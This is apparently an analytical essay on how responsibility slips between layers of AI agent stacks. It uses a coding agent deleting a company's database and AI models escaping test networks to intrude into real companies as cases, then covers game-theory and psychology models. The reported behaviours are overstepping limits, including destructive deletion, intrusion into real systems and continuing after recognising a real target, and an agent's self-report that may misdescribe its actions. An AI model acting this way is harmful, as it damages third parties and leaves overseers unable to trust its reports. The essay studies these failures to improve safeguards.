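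| Cursor (framework author) | Require approval before any command that deletes data on an outside service | Written rules and optional guardrails would hold the model back | Nothing in public that the same two outlets had seen |
| Railway (tool provider) | Extend the 48-hour delay to the API, make narrow tokens the default, tell customers about the disaster backups | Whoever holds a valid token intends the command | The agent misjudged its task and the token was too broad, but the API should have had the delay |
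| PocketOS (operator and user) | Keep the token where the agent could not read it, store a recent backup elsewhere | A token made for domain work could only change domains, and Railway's backups would survive a deletion | Cursor's safeguards and Railway's design had failed |

Those responsible for each layer can truthfully say that another layer could have prevented the loss. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, Railway's degree of responsibility is 1, because a delay in the API alone would have saved the database. PocketOS also scores 1 if the agent had no other token to find, and Cursor scores 1 if someone would have refused the command at an approval step.

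### Why the agent's confession proves little

Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, had not read Railway's documentation, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this as a written confession, and it became the most quoted part of the story.

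A language model asked for its reasons generates a likely answer from the text in its context rather than looking up a stored motive. By then, that text included the rules, the command, the disastrous result and the founder's question. An apology listing the broken rules was a likely answer whether or not those rules had any bearing on the earlier step. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* makes the related point that coding agents run on the same obsequious models as consumer chatbots. Futurism considers Crane's account not wholly reliable because it depends so heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis.

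The agent's confession seems to fit the facts only loosely. In it, the agent quotes a rule that forbids destructive commands in git (a program that tracks versions of code) unless the user asks for them, and confesses to breaking it. As worded, the rule did not cover what the agent did, because deleting a Railway volume is not a git command.

Some of the statements are still useful as leads. A complete session log would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation or looked up which environments used the volume. But only text that the model produced before the command could support the claim that it "guessed", and Crane's article contains none. Railway's account does not independently confirm the claim either. Abdelwahab writes that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step, but Railway received only a command and a token, so he presumably took this from Crane.

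The confession also omits the token's scope, the missing delay and the backups. Treating it as the full explanation repeats the mistake Leveson and Turner criticised after the Therac-25 accidents, when people found a software error and stopped looking for other causes.

### The tests that reached real companies

Before releasing a new model, AI companies test how well it can break into computers. A common format is *capture the flag*, in which the tester hides a piece of information in a simulated network and the model has to retrieve it. Testers often switch off the model's usual safeguards to measure its full ability. Such a test is safe only if the simulated network is closed.

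The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had reached the internet from Irregular's environment, or while interacting with it, and then entered the systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its simulated target and turned to a real company whose website shared the fictional company's name. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. In another run, software that Claude Mythos 5 published online ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. In the last, an internal research model entered another company's application.

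Irregular was also involved in the other three companies' cases. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website, again because the name of a fictional target matched a real domain. The next day, Meta confirmed a similar case to Gold, a CNN reporter. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites an unnamed source who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also changed the other company's internal systems. Google did not disclose its case until 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) writes that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, in a test whose fictional company shared a name with a real one. Irregular confirmed to her that the cause was the same as in the earlier cases.

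The companies learned of the problem in different ways and described it in different terms. Some of the details for Meta and Google come from Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* and TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*.

| Company | How it learned | How it described the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Its own review on 23 and 24 July | A "misunderstanding" with its partner, and a misconfiguration (Anthropic) |
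| OpenAI | Irregular told it on 29 July | A misconfiguration in the testing environment (OpenAI) |
| Meta | Irregular told it (Globes) | "A misconfiguration by Irregular" (Gold) |
| Google | Irregular told it in late July | A bug in the testing environment (TechRadar) |

Irregular was not involved in every such incident that summer. OpenAI treats the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face as separate. It also describes runs at the UK's AI Security Institute in which the institute deliberately switched on internet access and models then went beyond the permitted targets.

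### Who was supposed to isolate the test

Anthropic calls the same event both a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding", but these are different failures. If Irregular agreed to close the network and then set it up wrongly, it failed at a task it was responsible for. If the two sides never settled whether the network should be closed, closing it may have been nobody's responsibility. None of the companies has published the agreement that would show which happened.

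Some evidence suggests a misunderstanding. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that internet access was available unintentionally, but also that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular "weren't fully aligned" on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically had internet access. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers "to prevent future misunderstandings". One possible reading is that Irregular's engineers considered a connection normal for this kind of test, while Anthropic's staff wrote instructions that ruled it out. This reading conflicts with Meta's statement, which blames Irregular alone.

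Neither company made sure that the network was closed, whoever was responsible for closing it. Anthropic admits that neither knew about the open connection. It says that both could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Anthropic had also left off the classifiers and monitoring that normally accompany its released models, which it says would have blocked what happened. Leaving them off made sense for the measurement, but it meant that the setup depended on isolation that nobody had verified.

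Irregular checked its fictional names against real companies but missed the match. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who says Irregular's post gives three incompatible explanations. Irregular attributes the match to a human oversight, says the domain was too little known for its check to catch, and warns that new domains can appear after engineers have designed a test. Irregular has promised to check the names again before each run, which directly addresses only the last explanation.

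Irregular's defence of its monitoring is stronger, though incomplete. The company points out that the logs of a hacking test consist largely of attacks, so software that looks for suspicious behaviour flags nearly everything. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Co-founder Omer Nevo makes the same argument in Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*. But this explains only why it is hard to judge what a model is doing. If the network is meant to be closed, any outgoing connection is a fault, whatever the model is using it for. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security specialist at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026) that preventing internet access is a matter of "basic control measures". According to Semafor's unnamed source, Irregular has since cut off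 internet access entirely until it has a new containment process.

### How long it took anyone to notice

The earliest of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July happened in April, and Google's happened in May. Anthropic began its review only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It stopped its cyber tests the same day and told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. If Anthropic or Irregular had spotted the open connection in April, they could probably have prevented Gemini's intrusions a month later.

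The UK's AI Security Institute did much better in its own tests. According to OpenAI, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute had intentionally allowed internet access, so unusual traffic should have been harder to spot than on a network that was supposed to be closed.

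In some of the Irregular tests, the model itself was the only thing that stopped the intrusion. Anthropic reports that its research model ended the attack once its reasoning identified the target as real, while Opus 4.7 continued after reaching the same conclusion. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but concluded again that everything was simulated. Anthropic cautions against drawing a trend from three uncontrolled cases. Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's view that it had no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. This argument is weak because the model stopped only after it had entered real companies' systems, and isolation, the safeguard that should have kept it out, had failed.

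The companies also differed in how much blame they publicly accepted. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but it also described the incidents as closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure. OpenAI promised to review how it and outside testers agree on scope, isolation, monitoring and stopping conditions, which suggests that its earlier arrangements did not fully specify these. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter calling such misconfigurations unacceptable and requesting federal standards on testing and containment.

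A larger problem with Irregular's account is that it conflicts with Anthropic's. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario and says that the later disclosures are not materially separate incidents. Anthropic says that its three incidents each involved a different scenario, and only one depended on the matching name. All three involved the open connection.

### With and without a contractor

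Nearly everything known about both cases comes from companies describing their own failures, with customers and possibly courts in mind. Crane had already contacted lawyers when he posted. The most credible statements are those that hurt the company making them, such as Railway's admission that its API lacked a delay or Anthropic's that it had not noticed the connection. Claims that limit the damage deserve more doubt. Irregular's post gives a rate but no total number of incidents, and Woodward told The Record that an outsider could not falsify anything in it. Even a careful internal review can miss cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic did not discover a fourth incident, from January, until August.

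These two cases show that every company in a stack can fail to perform a fallback duty, even when several of them have the means to. Both became public because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often agents cause such losses or how often some layer prevents one.

PocketOS had chosen Cursor and Railway separately, and neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions any agreement between the two companies about what an agent might delete. Cursor had no particular reason to know that Railway's API lacked the delay built into Railway's dashboard, and Railway treated the agent's command like one from any build script. The AI companies, by contrast, had hired Irregular for exactly this work and could discuss each test with it beforehand, yet the network was open and neither side had checked it. Hiring a contractor evidently does not assign the duty to check unless the parties also agree on who performs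 the check and who confirms it.

The working relationship helped more after someone had found the fault. Anthropic told Irregular on a Monday, and by Wednesday Irregular had told OpenAI. Crane had to alert Railway on social media and waited two days for a repair that took an hour.

PocketOS's loss was easier to detect than the intrusions. The company discovered it within minutes because the missing data was its own. The companies that the models broke into had no part in the tests and did not know about them, and the AI companies and Irregular lost nothing as long as the intrusions went unnoticed.

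## Why each layer leaves the failure to another

Even a careful, well-informed company can leave a failure for others to catch if it expects that checking will cost it money and that somebody else's check would do just as well. Game theorists and economists have modelled this choice, and psychologists have tested a similar one on people. Researchers have recently begun looking for the same pattern in teams of AI agents.

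### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which a whole group benefits if at least one member does a job, but whoever does it bears the burden. Each member does best by doing the job only if nobody else will. If they all leave it to someone else, none of them gets the benefit.

Suppose the medical-supplies shop's agent starts deleting far more records than a clean-up needs, and any one of N layers could notice and stop it. A layer that intervenes loses c in staff time and annoyed customers. Saving the records is worth b to each layer, and b is larger than c. A layer that intervenes therefore gets b − c, whatever the others do. A layer that does nothing gets b if at least one other layer intervenes, and 0 otherwise.

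Let each layer abstain with the same probability q. The chance that all of a layer's N − 1 partners abstain is then q^(N−1). The layers are in equilibrium, meaning that none could do better by changing only its own behaviour, when intervening and abstaining pay the same:

b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)).

Solving for q gives the probability that a given layer abstains:

q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

Nobody intervenes if all N layers abstain, which happens with probability

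q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

Suppose the burden of intervening, c, is a fifth of what a layer stands to lose, b, so c/b is 0.2. A single layer would always intervene. With two layers, each abstains 20% of the time and nobody acts in 4% of failures. With five, each abstains about 67% of the time and nobody acts in about 13%. The layers gain nothing by leaving the job to each other, since each ends up with b − c on average, the same as if it had always intervened. If a lower c brings c/b down to 0.01, nobody acts in only about 0.3% of failures with five layers.

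The formula assumes that the parties are equal, decide once and simultaneously, and cannot talk to each other. If they can talk, better outcomes are possible. Diekmann (1993) points out that the game also has N equilibria in which exactly one party acts, but that groups usually cannot reach them without coordination.

When the parties are unequal, the formula implies that the one with more to lose relative to its costs abstains more often. Suppose intervening would cost the database host half of what it would lose if neither acted, and the shop only a tenth. In the equilibrium where both act with some probability, each party's chance of abstaining must leave the other indifferent between acting and waiting, so the shop abstains 50% of the time and the host only 10%. Few people would expect companies to behave like this, so the formula is a poor forecast for unequal layers. Some layers may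 face no dilemma at all. A host with thousands of customers may lose less from one shop's deleted records than it would spend on looking into them, in which case it will never intervene of its own accord.

Experiments support the prediction that people volunteer less in larger groups, but researchers typically fail to find that the job goes undone more often, according to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025). The predicted rise from 4% to 13% is therefore less reliable than the predicted drop in volunteering. In *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, Guha (2020) offers a possible explanation, using a model where people are somewhat averse to unknown odds. In this model, larger groups contain some members who always volunteer and others who never do, so somebody is certain to act. In small groups, the chance that anyone acts may still fall as the group grows. A stack of five layers could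 count as either a small or a larger group.

### Who pays for a safeguard

Stopping an agent is a yes-or-no decision, but companies mostly decide how much to spend on safeguards beforehand. The economist Hal Varian studies that spending decision for computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. He distinguishes cases in which reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts (total effort), the smallest effort (weakest link) or the largest (best shot). All three occur in an agent stack.

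| Case | Example of an agent control | Who invests when each layer decides alone | Who should invest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total effort | Testing the agent for dangerous commands, if the layers share what they find | Only the layer with the most to gain per dollar of cost | The layer that can test most cheaply, and it should test more |
| Weakest link | Protecting a credential that several layers store | Every layer, but only as much as the one with the least to gain per dollar | Every layer equally, at a level that reflects all their losses together |
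| Best shot | Keeping a backup from which someone can restore the data | One layer, in Varian's account the one with the most to gain per dollar | The layer that can do it most cheaply |

A small example shows how much the last two columns can differ. Suppose that x units of effort reduce the probability of failure to e^(−x), so each further unit removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. A layer that gains v from a working system and gives up c per unit of effort stops adding effort when the probability of failure falls to c/v. Let the shop have v = 20 and c = 2, and the host v = 4 and c = 1. Left to itself, the shop would stop at a failure probability of 2/20, or 10%, and the host at 1/4, or 25%.

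If the control is shared testing, the shop does all of it and the probability of failure falls to 10%. The host does none because it would accept 25%. If the two maximised their joint gain, the host would do all the testing, since its staff cost half as much, and would continue until the probability fell to 1/24, or about 4%. The shop is therefore what Varian calls the "wrong" agent to do the work, and it also tests too little.

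With a shared credential, the chance of failure stays at the host's 25%, because the shop gains nothing from guarding its copy more carefully than the host guards the other one. If they acted together, each unit of effort would cost them 3 against a combined gain of 24, and they would keep adding effort until the chance of failure fell to 12.5%.

Varian treats the best-shot case as equivalent to the total-effort case, with the shop making the only backup. But with these numbers, a worse outcome is also stable. Suppose the host already keeps a backup that fails a quarter of the time. The shop will rely on it, because doing so gets the shop 20 × 0.75 = 15, while paying for a better backup of its own gets it only about 13.4. This is the volunteer's dilemma again, because either company could end up making the backup, and it may not be the one that would do it well.

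The order of decisions matters too. Suppliers usually publish their products before an operator chooses among them. Varian shows that in the total-effort case, a party that moves first can sometimes do nothing and leave the work to the next. He recommends letting the party with less to gain per dollar go first, because the party that cares more will then make up the difference. Agent stacks often follow this order already, since the operator comes last and tends to lose the most. But this order only preserves the shop's 10%, when the two could have achieved 4% together.

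Adding layers helps less than one would hope. Varian finds that when the parties are identical and their efforts add up, total effort stays the same however many parties there are, although the best total rises with each new party that would benefit. In the weakest-link case, if care is more burdensome for some parties than for others, reliability falls as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include a party for whom care is very burdensome.

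Varian also works out which penalties would correct these incentives. For testing, fining the host 20, the amount of the shop's loss, would give the host a stake of 24 and make it test down to 4%. Economists of law call a party in the host's position the least-cost avoider, and Varian warns that holding it alone liable is right only in rather special circumstances. For the credential, making companies pay for failures however careful they were does not generally produce the right effort. A court has to set a standard of care and hold liable whoever fell below it.

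### Why counting safeguards misleads

Companies often describe their protection by listing the safeguards. Suppose that a stack has five checks, each misses 10% of failures, and the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one check makes a miss by another no more likely. The share of failures that gets past all five is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that each layer knows about the other four, spends less on its own check, and misses 60%. The share becomes 0.6^5, or about 8%. All five safeguards are still on the list, but nearly 8,000 times as many failures get through. A single careful check that misses 10% would do almost as well as these five, and it would do better if each of the five missed more than about 63%. In the volunteer's dilemma with c/b at 0.2, each of five layers abstained 67% of the time, so a miss rate of 60% is not a far-fetched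 figure for parties that rely on each other.

The checks are also probably not independent. In the shop's stack, several checks might accept any command that carries a valid credential, so a command with a stolen or overly broad credential would pass them all. If only 2% of failures have a feature that defeats every check, at least 2% get through even when each check is careful. That is 2,000 times the figure we got by multiplying, and a sixth check that misses the same feature would not reduce it.

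After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States Congress to pay for more guards and patrols at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why more guards might produce less security. One cause can defeat several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-mode error. Guards may shirk because they count on their colleagues. And people who feel well protected may take greater risks, which Sagan called overcompensation. An operator would overcompensate if it gave its agent a broader credential because the host had introduced an undo period.

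Models give his argument some support. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows mathematically that a system with more redundancy can be less reliable when people free-ride on each other. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode errors. But a model can only show that such a reversal is possible. How often it happens depends on how much each party relaxes, because redundancy backfires only when the extra check weakens the others by more than it contributes. Even the five slack checks above together miss only 8%, compared with 60% for a single slack check.

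### What people do when others are present

The best-known evidence is an experiment that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968. Students sat alone in rooms and discussed college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, including one of a student who seemed to have a seizure. Of the participants who believed nobody else could hear the seizure, 85% went for help before the recording of it ended. That fell to 62% among those who believed one other person was listening, and 31% among those who believed four others were. Darley and Latané attributed this to *diffusion of responsibility*, meaning that each person feels less responsible when others share the duty.

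By these figures, a victim is about as likely to get help from five bystanders as from two, though the figures are usually quoted as bad news for victims. With two bystanders who each help 62% of the time, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.38², or about 86%. With five who each help 31% of the time, it is 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84%. The increase in numbers almost exactly offset each person's drop in helping, which is consistent with the later volunteer's dilemma experiments. If companies behaved like these students, four extra layers would add cost and almost no safety, but they would not make things worse.

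Later work suggests that the effect is real but depends on the situation. In a 2011 meta-analysis of 105 results from more than 7,700 participants, Peter Fischer and colleagues found that the presence of others modestly reduced helping, by about a third of a standard deviation, and did so less in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues later examined security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. Intervention was more likely when more bystanders were present. Unlike a burst of valid deletions, though, a street fight is obvious to everyone watching.

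Research on checking machines is closer to the situation in an agent stack. Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000 that adding a second crew member in a simulated cockpit did not reduce the errors people make when relying on automation. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026) asked students how they checked the output of language models, the kind of AI model inside most agents. Students reported testing the output in 33.2% of cases on individual assignments and 13.8% on team assignments. Part of that drop came from students who didn't use a language model on the first team assignment, but testing fell even more steeply among those who did, from 59.5% to 20.5%.

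The students' answers fit diffusion of responsibility, which *Less Deliberate in Teams* offers as one plausible mechanism, but they don't establish it. Team assignments differ from individual ones in other ways, such as how the group divides the work. A student whose partner wrote the tests may sensibly have skipped them.

### Teams of AI agents

An operator can also build a team of agents that divide a task, and those agents may leave a failure to each other before any company does. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this with five of Anthropic's Claude models. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The instructions set a safety goal of catching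 at least 95% of cases and a limit on average cost. No program could meet both, so the agents had to choose between them.

Teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, software written by teams caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than software written by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for two less capable models. When the task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave, and using a better model does not reliably close the gap.

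To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Adjusting for these behaviours removed 84% of the difference in safety on the sepsis task, and the remainder was no longer statistically significant. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Naming one agent as responsible for the whole system helped more, especially together with a written safety specification.

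This is the most direct evidence so far of diffusion of responsibility among AI agents, but it has several weaknesses. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, so it may have been more likely to find neglect in runs that ended badly, although it had to support every label with a quotation. The statistical explanation was much weaker for the recommender, where it held consistently for only one model. The project manager had also given each programmer a single module, so an agent that ignored the rest of the program was partly following instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues accept that staying within an assigned task can be sensible and that going beyond it can also cause harm.

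*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) offers less direct evidence. It reports 22,500 trials in which a model had to solve a problem while the prompt described other AI models as auditors. When two simulated auditors backed a wrong answer, GPT-5.4's accuracy on a set of software problems fell from 100% to 23%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did worse, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never followed the auditors. This result probably has more to do with conformity than with bystanders. A bystander leaves a job undone because someone else might do it, whereas GPT-5.4 was following others that had supposedly done it already and got it wrong. Shehata and Li regard the two influences as inseparable in their setting. The result still matters for anyone who relies on a model to check work that other models have approved.

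*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) had nine language models play the volunteer's dilemma in groups of three to ten, after publicly promising what they would do. The rate of broken promises stayed between 35% and 41%, with no trend by group size. The study's measure doesn't show how often the job went undone, but it suggests that an agent's promise to handle a problem is weak evidence that it will.

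Experiments that recreate famous studies need particular caution. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) recreates the intercom experiment, among other studies, with language-model agents. Darley and Latané's work was almost certainly in the models' training data, so they might reproduce the result without any tendency to leave real work to others. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that some classic effects appear in language models only when the prompt names the experiment, though its own bystander test has not yet been run. The hospital software is better evidence in this respect because nothing in the task resembled a well-known psychology experiment.

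### How far this applies to companies

The companies in an agent stack have months to decide, can take legal advice and can consult each other, whereas the students at the intercom were strangers who had a few minutes and no way to confer. Companies also don't feel guilt, embarrassment or a diluted sense of duty, at least not in the way a person does. The psychological findings therefore apply best to individual employees, such as a night-shift engineer at the database host who sees an odd burst of deletions and assumes the customer has seen it too. Diekmann's and Varian's models are a better guide to how a company sets its budget for safeguards, since they require only that safeguards cost money and that others share the benefit.

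Contracts can change those incentives. Rauh (2018) studies contracts inside a firm and describes arrangements that prevent free-riding because the employer either can tell which worker failed or punishes the whole team for a bad result. An agent stack often has neither arrangement. The shop's customers see only that their records are gone, and they can punish only the shop. The shop can change its host or its framework, but it first has to work out which was at fault, and it may have no contract that lets it penalise all of them together.

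Reputation depends on the same information. Suppose a check would cost the host $50,000 a year and would catch a failure that otherwise has a one-in-ten chance of happening each year. If the public blames the host for the failure, the host loses customers worth $2 million. When investigators trace half of such failures to the right company, skipping the check costs the host an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × $2 million = $100,000 a year, so it pays for the check. When they trace only one in ten, skipping costs $20,000 a year, so the host skips the check, even though its conscience and its customers are the same. PocketOS's host closed the gap in its deletion delay after PocketOS's founder publicly described the loss, which suggests that reputation influences companies once people can see who could have prevented the harm.

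Repeated dealings should also help, because a partner who does careless work can lose future business. But they also build trust, which leads partners to check each other less. The AI companies whose models broke into real businesses had a paid contractor with a reputation to protect, yet nobody verified that the test network was closed. After many tests without a visible problem, checking the network again must have seemed hardly worth the expense.

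## How duties are lost between one layer and the next

Many duties in an agent stack are lost before anyone faces a volunteer's dilemma, in which every company knows about the failure and hopes that another will deal with it. The company that could act may not have the information to see that anything needs doing, or its engineers may think the job belongs to someone else. Contracts can then assign the same job to a customer who has no means of doing it.

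### What each party can see

In a 2023 paper, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh studied what companies can know about each other in an algorithmic supply chain, a series of companies whose data and services combine into one system. Each company knows its direct suppliers and customers, but beyond a certain point it cannot tell who else is involved or what they are doing. Cobbe, Veale and Singh call this point the *accountability horizon*. The medical-supplies shop knows its database host, but perhaps not the cloud company that stores the host's backups. The framework author may not know that the shop exists.

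*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes what each party in such a chain knows. The model developer knows the model's limitations and how it tends to fail, but not how anyone will use it. The companies that adapt the model for a particular purpose are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. The business that deploys the agent understands its own purpose best, but may not know about weaknesses that others found earlier.

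More testing by the developer only partly helps, because an agent that does well in one place can do badly in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a follow-up to the trial in which Claude ran Anthropic's office shop. Anthropic used improved models and added a second agent as chief executive, and the results in its own offices were much better. But when the Wall Street Journal tried the same system at its own headquarters, the shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red, having ordered live fish and handed out a PlayStation 5 for free. If Anthropic had run the trial only in its own offices, it could have told customers in good faith that the agent had become much more reliable.

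Reed and colleagues give several reasons why a business may not know the risks in the agent it uses. Suppliers may keep known risks to themselves, most likely to protect commercial secrets, or may not realise they have created a risk. Other risks arise only when products from different suppliers work together, and can do so even if every product works as designed.

Suppose the shop's agent sends a customer a $60 refund. The harness resends any request that gets no answer within 30 seconds, a sensible precaution against dropped connections. The payment company usually answers in two seconds but takes 40 on its busiest days, and it carries out every valid request it receives. On such a day, the answer to the first request arrives ten seconds after the harness has sent the second. The harness accepts that answer, the model reports one refund, and the customer receives $120.

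Many payment companies let the sender attach a label to each request so that they can recognise a repeat. Without a label, the company cannot distinguish a repeat from a second genuine refund of the same amount. But somebody has to attach the label, and the framework author may not know which tools accept one, while the shop never sees the individual requests.

Disclosure rules don't cover risks that depend on where a model is used. The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document its training and testing and to inform the companies that build on it. Reed and colleagues point out that this information is generic. A developer must document known bias risks in the training data, but it doesn't have to predict how a bank's risks in Frankfurt would differ from those in London, and it probably couldn't.

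Information about finished agents is often harder to find. For the *2025 AI Agent Index*, Leon Staufer and colleagues recorded what developers had published about 30 prominent agents. They found no internal safety test results for 25 of them and nothing about outside testing for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents came with published safety evaluations of the agent's own behaviour. Some of the other developers may have run tests and kept the results private. A large customer might get to see those results under a confidentiality agreement, but a small shop has to rely on what is public.

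Companies also have a reason not to monitor their AI closely. Reed and colleagues observe that a firm that does so can no longer claim ignorance and may have to intervene. For example, if the database host studied its customers' deletions, it might discover a pattern of mistakes by agents and then have to act on it. Ignorance is a weaker excuse if the host already had a duty to read its logs.

Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded this research. But Reed and colleagues want regulation to cover companies further up the supply chain, such as Microsoft, so they probably didn't write their conclusion to please the sponsor.

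### Where developers think their job ends

Software engineers deliberately hide information from each other. The computer scientist David Parnas argued in 1972 that programs are easier to change when each module hides its design decisions from the others. Programmers then need to know only what to send to a module and what it will return. This lets a framework author support a new database without learning how the database host stores its backups. But an agent about to delete a disk needs information about how the backups are stored. At PocketOS, the agent's harness could send Railway a valid deletion command that didn't indicate what would happen to the backups.

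The same division affects what engineers regard as their job. For a study published in 2023, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, open-source projects and universities about guidelines that tell engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm. The engineers often felt that the questions in these guidelines were outside their power, abilities or responsibility. Concern for customers and reputation influenced which of the recommended tasks they did. They left others to lower-status staff, or believed that the next or previous person in the supply chain would do them.

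The study is based on only 27 interviews, so it cannot show how common this attitude is, and it was done before agents were widely used. It does explain how a duty can be lost without anyone being careless. The developer of a general-purpose harness can reasonably expect the shop to think about its own use, while the shop can reasonably expect the developer to have thought about dangerous commands.

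Default settings often lead each layer to expect that the other has made a decision. Suppose a framework has an approval step for deletions, and its author leaves it off because many operators find it annoying. The shop keeps the default, assuming an expert chose it for safety. Each thinks the other decided whether the shop's deletions need approval. Railway's token page made the same misunderstanding easy.

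More recent evidence suggests that people building agents accept at least part of the job. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by Melissa Pan and colleagues, combines a survey of 306 practitioners with 20 detailed case studies. About 70% relied on instructions to an existing model without training it further, so they had little influence over the model itself and limited it from outside. In 68% of cases, the agent could take at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work.

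These figures count against the idea that everyone leaves safety to someone else, though teams that answer surveys may be more careful than most. The figures cover only controls within a builder's own product, so they do not show whether anyone looks for failures between products, such as the double refund. Someone who reads every message from the agent would still see only one refund.

### What the terms of service hand on

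A supplier's terms of service, unlike an engineer's assumptions, are written down, and a court may enforce them. Law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (9 November 2026) warns that one of the biggest builders of AI has updated its Commercial Terms to make businesses "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The wording matches Meta's. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes more of the clause, including that customers "assume any and all risks associated with such AI features".

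Meta had already withdrawn the clause temporarily. It first postponed the new terms from October to 20 November (The Express Tribune, *Meta pauses planned terms updates, keeps existing rules in place*, 2026), and by 5 November it had put them on hold indefinitely (Tameez, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*, 2026). The pause is little evidence of how Meta now views responsibility for AI mistakes. Legal 500's *I Almost Told The Reporter There Was Nothing Here* (2026) attributes it to objections to a different provision, which would have let Meta crawl businesses' websites and use the content for training.

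National Law Review reports that Meta treated continued use of its products as acceptance of its new terms and told businesses that disagreed to stop using the products commercially. Many organisations do not know how many accounts carry their brand, because marketing teams and outside agencies often run them without involving legal or IT staff. A company could therefore have taken on responsibility for an agent that its lawyers had never heard of. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce terms introduced this way. Legal 500 cites a 2007 case in which an American appeals court rejected terms that a telephone company had posted on its website without telling customers. But even when a customer has been properly notified, nobody there may have started checking the agent's work.

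Other terms put similar burdens on the customer. National Law Review explains that Meta's separate Business AI Terms require a business to indemnify Meta, or cover its losses and legal fees, for claims over the business's use of its agent. If the agent misstates a refund policy on WhatsApp, the business may face a claim from its customer and also have to pay for Meta's defence. OpenAI's terms for its ChatGPT Business Hub include a release, which is a promise not to bring certain claims. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that OpenAI revised the terms on 18 November so that the release covers claims arising from a business's own agent. One lawyer told Digiday that customers could still sue for monetary damages.

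This approach predates agents. An archived 2023 version of OpenAI's *Business terms* made customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, including their end users' activity. In 2023 most of that activity was people typing questions. When an agent works unattended for hours, the same wording would cover actions that nobody at the customer chose. Loyal Agents, which compares the terms of AI products, classifies the consumer terms of OpenAI, Google and xAI as allocating risk implicitly, through provisions such as "as-is" service and caps on liability.

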